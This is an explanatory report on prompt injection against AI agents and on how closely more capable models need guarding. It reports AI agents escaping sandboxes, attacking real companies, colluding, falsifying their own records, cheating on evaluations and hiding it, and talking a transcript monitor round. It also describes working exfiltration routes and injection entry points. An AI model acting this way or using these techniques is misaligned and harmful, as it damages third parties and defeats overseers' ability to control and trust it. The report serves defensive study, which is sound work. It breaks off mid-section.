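Training nearly eliminated the attacks that look like gibberish but did much less against those written in plain language. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably explains part of this difference. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP still worked so well on the calendar.

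If Google had tested Gemini 2.5 only with old attacks, the model would have seemed much harder to hijack than it was. A set of 1,799 prompts containing planted text optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model but only 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. However, the TAP attack needed about 2,000 queries to Gemini 2.5 to find text that worked nearly every time.

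When Google added a simple warning after the untrusted text telling Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate with the calendar fell from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for instance to book a flight.

Shi and colleagues conclude that "More capable models aren't necessarily more secure." Their data support this but can't show how secure Gemini 2.5 would have been with its new abilities and no new training.

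### Comparisons between developers

The security company Gray Swan ran the largest test with human attackers, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. AI companies and the British and American governments supported it. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's reply to the user also had to give no sign of that action.

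Attackers hijacked every model at least sometimes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5 per cent, followed by the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 per cent and the smallest, Haiku 4.5, at 1.3 per cent. Within this family, the more capable models were harder to hijack, the opposite of the pattern among the untrained Llamas.

Across all the developers, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation (−0.31) between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With so few models, a correlation that size could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

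Some of the progress between generations may also be smaller than it looks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But participants had developed some of those attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part. This favours the newer model, much as Google's old prompts favoured Gemini 2.5.

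A newer test gives the Claude pattern less support. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a command line and 40 long tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server. They hid instructions, drawn from a set of 56 attacks, in files, program output and other places the agent would come across. Attacks succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time against GPT-5, 12.6 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent against the small GPT-5-Nano.

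GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It finished the user's work in 94 per cent of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would usually have seen nothing wrong. Without attacks, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each completed 92.5 per cent of the tasks, but half as many attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4. Something other than general ability must explain that difference, probably better training.

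Size had no consistent effect among the open models either. The larger Llama and Gemma models resisted attacks better than the smaller ones, but among three Qwen models the largest had the highest attack success rate and the smallest had the lowest.

### Why the same model gets such different scores

It would be a mistake to infer from the competition's 0.5 per cent and INFUSE's 26.3 per cent that Opus 4.5 is 50 times as secure as GPT-5. Success rates for a single model vary about as widely from one test to another:

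| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AgentDojo, simulated tools | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | INFUSE, command line | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 | SEP, an unrelated instruction in a text, best of six versions | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition attacks that had worked on some model, replayed | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's set of very strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
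| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |

The AgentDojo and SEP figures come from Chen and colleagues, who ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the result for very strong attacks. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

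Much of the variation comes from which attacks a test includes. The competition's rate covers everything people tried, including beginners' first attempts. If five of 1,000 attempts work, the rate is 0.5 per cent. Removing the 900 weakest failures and rerunning the other 100 attempts would give a rate of around 5 per cent for the same model.

Results also depend on how a test detects success. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model read the record of each run and decide whether the attack had worked, and they separately checked for traces such as stolen files or altered passwords. GPT-5.4 was half as vulnerable as GPT-5 when judged by the language model, but the check for traces put the two closer together, at 19.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 per cent for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, 3.2 per cent, but that figure is misleading because a spending limit cut its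 runs short.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22 per cent worked again. Some of the others might also have failed if repeated in the original program, since an attack that works once doesn't always work a second time.

Changes in the attacker can make a newer model look less secure. VentureBeat reports that in the system card for Opus 4.8, which came after Opus 4.6, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7 per cent of single attempts against a coding agent, or 2 per cent with Anthropic's extra safeguards. The rise from the earlier zero could mean that Claude became less secure at coding, but a stronger attacker or harder tasks could also explain it.

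### Where the attack enters

Even a ranking from one well-designed test may not hold when the attack comes by another route. An agent reads both what its tools return, such as the text of an email, and a description of what each tool is for. Someone who supplies a malicious tool can plant instructions in either place.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) planted the same text in a tool's output and in its description for 13 models, keeping everything else the same. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time through the output and 74.6 per cent through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. Which of these two models a company judged safer would therefore depend on whether it tested only outputs or only descriptions.

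Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 switched order when the entry point changed. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so the ranking at one entry point barely predicted the ranking at the other. Most models, however, were not much more vulnerable at their worse entry point than through tool outputs. The median difference was only 1.4 percentage points, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the average increase.

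The weak points are fairly predictable. Sakib and colleagues used three groups of tasks to predict each model's worse entry point in a fourth, and were right 77 per cent of the time. Developers could therefore find many of these weaknesses by testing more entry points. Defences also need to be tested on more than one entry point, because repeating the user's request or marking untrusted text protected tool outputs much better than tool descriptions.

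### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act, which could give them time to recognise an attack. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested this by controlling how long open models reasoned. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of planted instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75 per cent with 16,000. Zaremba et al. (2025) had earlier found a similar benefit in OpenAI's o1 models.

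The prompts in the QwQ test included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data. Longer reasoning helped the model apply that rule, but it might help much less where nobody has stated one. Reasoning helped only slightly against Gray Swan's replayed attacks, which succeeded 35 per cent of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30 per cent with it, though this wasn't a controlled test of reasoning length.

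Reasoning can also create a new vulnerability. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found more of the attacker's content in models' reasoning as the reasoning got longer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of runs free of such content fell from about 90 per cent to under 20 per cent. This doesn't always mean the attack succeeded, because a model may mention a planted instruction and then reject it. But some models can call tools while they are still reasoning, so a harmful call can do damage before the model reconsiders.

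Most models in the competition had their reasoning switched off, so its results may overstate how vulnerable those models are in normal use. But even with extended reasoning switched on, Opus 4.6 failed to resist 17.8 per cent of single attacks through a graphical interface.

### The models of summer 2026

The best recent comparison covers several developers' models on one benchmark. Anthropic published the results alongside Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them. Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

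| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Opus 5 was hijacked less than half as often as its predecessor, while GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5. This suggests that greater capability doesn't automatically make a model harder to hijack. OpenAI reported low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

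Anthropic helped develop the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American AI institutes, according to TechFeed, so it isn't a neutral judge of this comparison. TechFeed says the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older one on which Claude models had little room left to improve. Claude also did best in the competition, where participants couldn't see the models' names, so its lead probably isn't just due to Anthropic's choice of test, though the exact size of the lead is less certain.

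The most striking claim, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded about 31 per cent of the time before safeguards engaged. If the newer figure includes safeguards, the two aren't directly comparable. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would also be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Even so, a fall from 31 per cent to near zero would remove most of the risk from the kinds of attack Anthropic tried. Given what happened to Gemini 2.5, outsiders need to confirm the result by designing new attacks against Opus 5 itself.

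### How much persistence gains an attacker

Even a success rate of 0.5 per cent is a risk when attackers can try again. By the formula from the pessimists' case, 200 independent attempts at that rate have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

Repeated attempts on a real model aren't independent, so the risk grows more slowly than it would if they were. Gray Swan's very strong attacks hijacked Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99 per cent. The difference arises because some situations are much harder for the attacker than others. For example, attacks on an agent might succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate would be 5 per cent, but an attacker who kept trying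 would still succeed in only one of the ten scenarios.

Persistence still helps attackers in scenarios where attacks can succeed. The number of successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. They found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

An attacker can also make most of the attempts before contacting the victim. TAP ran about 2,000 queries on practice data, and the resulting text then worked on private data that hadn't been used to develop it. Developing a highly successful attack against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. Blocking a sender after three suspicious emails therefore gives a company little protection, because the first email may be enough.

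Attacks developed against one model can also work on others. Of the 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to hijack the best-defended model therefore has to practise on a comparable one, whose developer then has a chance to notice.

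The competition also made attacks easier by letting participants see the conversation and telling them exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a criminal would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. An attacker who can respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

### Capability, training and persistence compared

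Comparing results within a single test gives a rough idea of how much each factor matters. Training alone cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on the larger Qwen model about twelvefold. Moving from the smallest Claude 4.5 model to the largest cut the success rate in the competition by a factor of 2.6, but moving from the smaller untrained Qwen model to the larger one raised the AgentDojo rate almost eightfold. On Anthropic's benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts at Opus 5 succeeded ten times as often as those who had one.

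These figures fit the idea that capability strengthens whatever training has taught. Greater capability would help a model that has learned whose instructions to trust apply that lesson to unfamiliar cases, but without that lesson it would only make the model better at following anyone's instructions. The evidence doesn't prove this, because Anthropic may have trained its largest model most carefully. The larger of Chen and colleagues' Llama models also remained easier to hijack under adaptive attack even after training, which doesn't fit the idea well.

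A more resistant model can still be hijacked more often if it is given wider access, as in the pessimists' calculation. The success rate of a single attempt fell from 0.5 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 0.2 per cent with Opus 5, so a company should expect more hijacks than before if it lets the newer agent read more than two and a half times as many hostile messages.

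## Whether more capable models must themselves be guarded more closely

Training a model to ignore planted instructions protects it from outsiders who want to steer it. An AI company also has to prevent theft of the model and keep its agents within the limits of their tasks even when no outsider is steering them. The pessimists expect both jobs to grow as models become more capable.

### Protecting the weights

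A thief compares the cost of stealing a model's weights with what they are worth. If an operation costs $20 million and has a one in ten chance of success, it pays only when the weights are worth more than $200 million. Few thieves would value a model that drafts emails that highly, but a government might place a far higher value on one that finds zero-days. A company that trains a more capable model therefore gives stronger attackers a reason to try, and its defences have to improve just to keep the risk where it was.

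A stolen model loses value with time, though. AISI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and found that recent open models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. For hacking, a thief who steals a leading model therefore gets roughly a half-year lead over someone who waits for a comparable open one. The company can worry less about last year's weights, but it still has to guard each new model.

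Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out a widely used scale for these defences in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to a summary of the same title by the security company Irregular, they identified 38 distinct attack methods, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, and defined five security levels. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A company at the first level (SL1) can fend off amateurs. SL3 is meant to hold against cybercrime gangs and insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the company a priority target, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

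The top level is probably also the hardest to test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of detailed requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. A company can hire testers to imitate a criminal gang, but it will struggle to find any who can imitate attackers that advanced. Securing a model's weights also doesn't protect the methods used to create them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers 44 ways to obtain a company's methods, and an employee could reveal some of those methods in a short conversation.

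Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company responded when its security team decided in April 2026 that its "exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Mythos had become good enough to interest well-resourced attackers, and staff were using far more autonomous agents than the old access controls could handle. Roughly 150 product engineers and some researchers from model training moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights or to customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

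This is close to the pessimists' claim, and it comes from a company describing its own experience. But most of the teams had met their targets by early summer and could go back to their usual work. Much of the effort was therefore one-off work to catch up, although the new defences still need upkeep.

### Safeguards tied to capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards once a model passes a set level of capability. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the framework's Critical level. In tests, it broke out of a web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, so OpenAI concluded that it met the threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, the company must guard against both criminals who use the model and unauthorised acts by the model itself.

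In August OpenAI had already paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists tighter isolation, closer monitoring of tool use and encrypted checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training, and someone who steals an encrypted one can't use it without the key.

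Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It says it set these goals because it expects rapid progress. The security goal covers sabotage and manipulation of Anthropic's models as well as theft.

By design, frameworks of this kind predict that security work will grow with capability, but they aren't evidence that anyone did the work. Anthropic first deployed models with filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters weren't running on some contractors' traffic, and 133 million chats went through without them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. It also admits that its security drive in April overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its next problem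 occurred.

### Agents that left their tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing whether tens of thousands of agents could exploit particular software flaws, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

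Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks because of a fault in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. They also worked on falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR checked contained small alterations. All these figures are approximate, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" and a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

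OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents in July and a fourth in August, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The table is based on the alignment assessment Anthropic published in September.

| Model | Runs | What happened to real systems | How the model described its target |
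|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published malicious software, which 15 systems installed, and got into a security vendor's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, read user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | 1 | It got into one outside system | Simulated, until it realised otherwise and stopped |
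| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It got into an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The risk on an impossible task was probably much higher than the one-in-23,500 average, since a model that can finish its exercise has little reason to go outside it. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, failed because of another configuration error, and tried seven more times.

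Nobody noticed these incidents as they happened. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the company did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The fourth incident turned out to be even older, from January.

Britain's AISI had a similar experience. According to its incident report, it ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityBrief UK. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that a second testing firm reported further cases the same day. AISI called the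 incident a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

### Whether the setting explains it

Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no filters. OpenAI points out that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use that access. Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and its later checks support this. The cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it has studied in depth.

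Clear instructions would also have helped, at least with one model. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model went on to engage with the real company's site about 69 per cent of the time. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases were harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently knew that the target was real but assumed it had permission.

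Mythos 5 was more persistent. It continued even after Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, though it mentioned possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The setting can't be the whole explanation. Five of AISI's seven models had the same access as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI reported no such actions by them. In the Hugging Face case, the agents escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, rather than being let out by mistake. A weaker model with the same impossible task might have been just as willing to leave, but it wouldn't have found the way out.

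### Whether capability explains it

AISI has since tested the behaviour in full simulation, where no real system could be harmed. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol. It scored 59 per cent on one set of tasks and Sol scored 27 per cent, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

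In OpenAI's own simulations of ordinary coding work, however, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be right, because coding tasks seldom give an agent a reason to attack anyone. But OpenAI warns that models may detect that they are being tested, which limits how much the lower count proves. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

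Two models are too few to establish a trend, since any two unequal rates will look like a rise or a fall. Astra and Sol differ in training as well as capability.

Anthropic compared eight of its models. It simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident and counted the runs, out of 150, in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It also counted attempts to escape the sandbox in a separate set of coding and engineering tasks.

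| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both measures, although Anthropic describes it as the most capable of the eight models. If capability were the main cause, it should have done worst. Up to Mythos 5, the figures in the first column do seem to rise with capability, and anyone who had stopped testing there might well have concluded that they did.

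The exact percentages deserve little weight because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doubts that the results rank the models precisely. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Training experiments give better evidence about the cause, because they change a model's habits while leaving its abilities much the same. Anthropic compared the finished Mythos 5 with a version that had the same first half of training but then practised more tasks designed to teach limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale of how readily a model argues away rules and warning signs, that version averaged 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave such tasks out of the final model. It had done so partly because it suspected they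 made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable.

In the other experiment, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case. The variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, but the eight ordinary models, including Opus 4.8, never did.

Training, then, strongly affects how often an agent oversteps, and capability limits what it can reach when it does. By the expected-loss formula, a company can need more protection even as its models behave better. If serious incidents fall from 73 to 34 but each does three times the damage, expected losses rise by about 40 per cent.

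### Guards that a model can talk round

Capability may also make oversteps harder to notice. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident. The model's written reasoning described everything as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

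Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution, since the same monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. A check that Anthropic uses in Claude Code to judge each action before it runs would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. A company seems to need several kinds of monitor, each tested against models that argue well.

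AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its hacking evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it afterwards. Campus Technology reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. If this trend continues, monitors will have to rely more on what agents do, which takes more recording and checking.

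### The work that followed

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until a person could review them. The company also built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test, ends the run and alerts someone.

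Outside testers who get models with reduced safeguards now have to cut off the internet by default, let the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision before the real test, confirm that each task can be solved, and watch the runs live. They also have to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model may find to be false, such as "You do not have internet access".

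Some of the relevant work began before anyone knew of the incidents. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge each task that the software flagged. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Open-source maintainers face a similar backlog of flaw reports, but Anthropic could stop adding to its own backlog.

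AISI also changed its testing. On 1 October it published an update on its new security measures and the remaining work, and on 12 October it set out the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need.

Guarding models closely can also hinder defenders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models' safeguards interfered, and it turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

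### A comparison that could separate the causes

Investigating a single incident can show what went wrong, but it can't easily separate the effects of capability from those of training. On 23 October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and METR has an agreement with Anthropic for an independent inquiry of at least eight weeks. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

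With that access, researchers could train several models of different capability, each with and without the same tasks for teaching limits. They could then test every version on the same simulated exercises. Some exercises would be impossible, and some would state the limits clearly while others left them vague. If weak and strong models both overstepped in 20 per cent of runs without the extra training and in 2 per cent with it, training would explain the behaviour, and developers could largely fix it. If the strong models still overstepped in 10 per cent of runs after the same training, their greater capability would be adding a separate risk.

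The researchers would have to count attempts separately from successes, because a weak model that tries and fails is no better behaved than a strong one that succeeds. They would also need to test models from several developers on exercises that do not change from model to model. To measure security work, they should record how many hours people spend isolating, monitoring and investigating each model, since a model that oversteps half as often may still take longer to guard.

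## What this means for agents with tool access

A company that deploys an agent usually can't retrain the model inside it, but it decides what the agent may read, whom it may write to and which actions need a person's approval. These choices can limit the damage from a hijack even if the model is no harder to fool.

An assistant that reads an employee's mail, searches company files and sends mail can be hijacked by a hostile message. In an illustrative case, attackers send it 200 such messages a month and 0.5 per cent of them work, so the company should expect an average of one hijack a month. If each hijack leaks files worth $20,000 to the company, the expected loss is $20,000 a month. More than a third of months would still pass without a hijack, so one such month is weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

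The company then upgrades to a model that obeys only 0.1 per cent of hostile messages. If nothing else changed, the expected loss would fall to $4,000. But because the new model is better, the company also connects it to the sales and support inboxes, where it receives 1,000 hostile messages a month, so the company can again expect one hijack a month. If the assistant can now pay invoices too, a hijack might cost $60,000 instead of $20,000, which would triple the company's original expected loss even though the new model is five times as hard to hijack.

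### Principles from 1975

Least privilege is much older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted it to limit the damage from accidents as well as attacks, which suits agents. Four of their other principles are also useful here:

- fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless someone has granted it
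- complete mediation: the system checks every access, whichever route it takes
- separation of privilege: a dangerous action needs two keys, held by different parties
- psychological acceptability: protection is easy enough to use that people apply it correctly out of habit

In a case from Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, an agent got around a file restriction because the system lacked complete mediation. Google's coding tool Antigravity was set by default not to open files on a project's ignore list, which often contain passwords. In a test attack, the agent tried its two file-reading tools, and both blocked the request. It then read the same file through the command line, which didn't enforce the list. A weaker model might have stopped after the first tool blocked it.

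Least privilege can limit losses even when the model fails to detect an attack. The mail assistant, for example, could search only one team's folder instead of the whole company's files. If that folder holds a twentieth of the valuable material, a typical theft costs $1,000 instead of $20,000, though the saving will be smaller if attackers are after that team's files. For payments, the company could restrict the assistant to existing suppliers and $2,000 per payment, which would cut the cost of a hijack from $60,000 to about $22,000.

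### Three properties that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, gives a quick way to spot the riskiest designs. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker uses the untrusted content to insert an instruction, and the external communication to send out the private data. The mail assistant has all three, and a mailbox alone supplies both the private data and the untrusted content.

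Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea, but its properties are somewhat broader.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |

"Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a record or placing an order. Suppose an agent reads complaints from the public and can cancel orders in a shop's database, but can't send anything out. It falls outside the trifecta because it can't leak data, but it has all three of Meta's properties, and a stranger might get it to cancel other people's orders.

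Under Meta's rule, an agent may have at most two of the three within one session. If a job needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta applies this to an email assistant much like the one above. The company could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

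Meta's rule applies to a single session and allows an agent to move between configurations. For instance, the agent can browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. That order protects against data theft, because instructions picked up on the web can no longer make the agent send anything out. A new session doesn't help much if the agent begins by reading notes from the last one, since the notes may contain a planted instruction. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and lists agents' own mistakes and excessive permissions among the risks the rule doesn't cover.

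### Closing every way out

Willison thinks the ability to communicate is usually the easiest of the three to remove, because an assistant that can't read mail or files is of little use. However, stopping an agent from sending messages is seldom enough. It can also leak data by putting it in a web address, which it then requests by loading an image, following a link or running a search.

Several products have leaked data despite restrictions that looked sound. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork needed approval to send mail anywhere except the user's own inbox. But messages to that inbox could contain images stored on an attacker's server, and when the user opened the message, the request for the image carried the data out. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to a list of approved sites. Anthropic's own service was on the list, so attackers gave the agent a key to their own Anthropic account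 and had it upload the victim's files there.

The Claude chat app had a stricter rule. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a page for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer allowing the third kind of address.

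Each of these leaks had a specific cause that the company could find and remove, unlike a model's general tendency to follow instructions. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, targets the same part of the attack by using fixed rules to restrict outgoing network requests. It doesn't remove planted instructions. Willison likes it, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's security chief recommends it for people at higher risk and acknowledges that it makes the product less useful.

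### Keeping the planner away from the mail

Cutting a connection would limit an agent whose job is to answer mail. A system can instead keep all three powers but prevent outside text from controlling how it uses them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives the contents of an email. A quarantined model reads the email and has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, the privileged model receives only a label such as "email summary 1", and can use ordinary software to show the user the text stored under that label.

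Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) explains both with one example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. With two models alone, the notes can't change the assistant's plan, but they still supply the name and address it uses. An attacker who can edit the notes can therefore replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant will send them the document.

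CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

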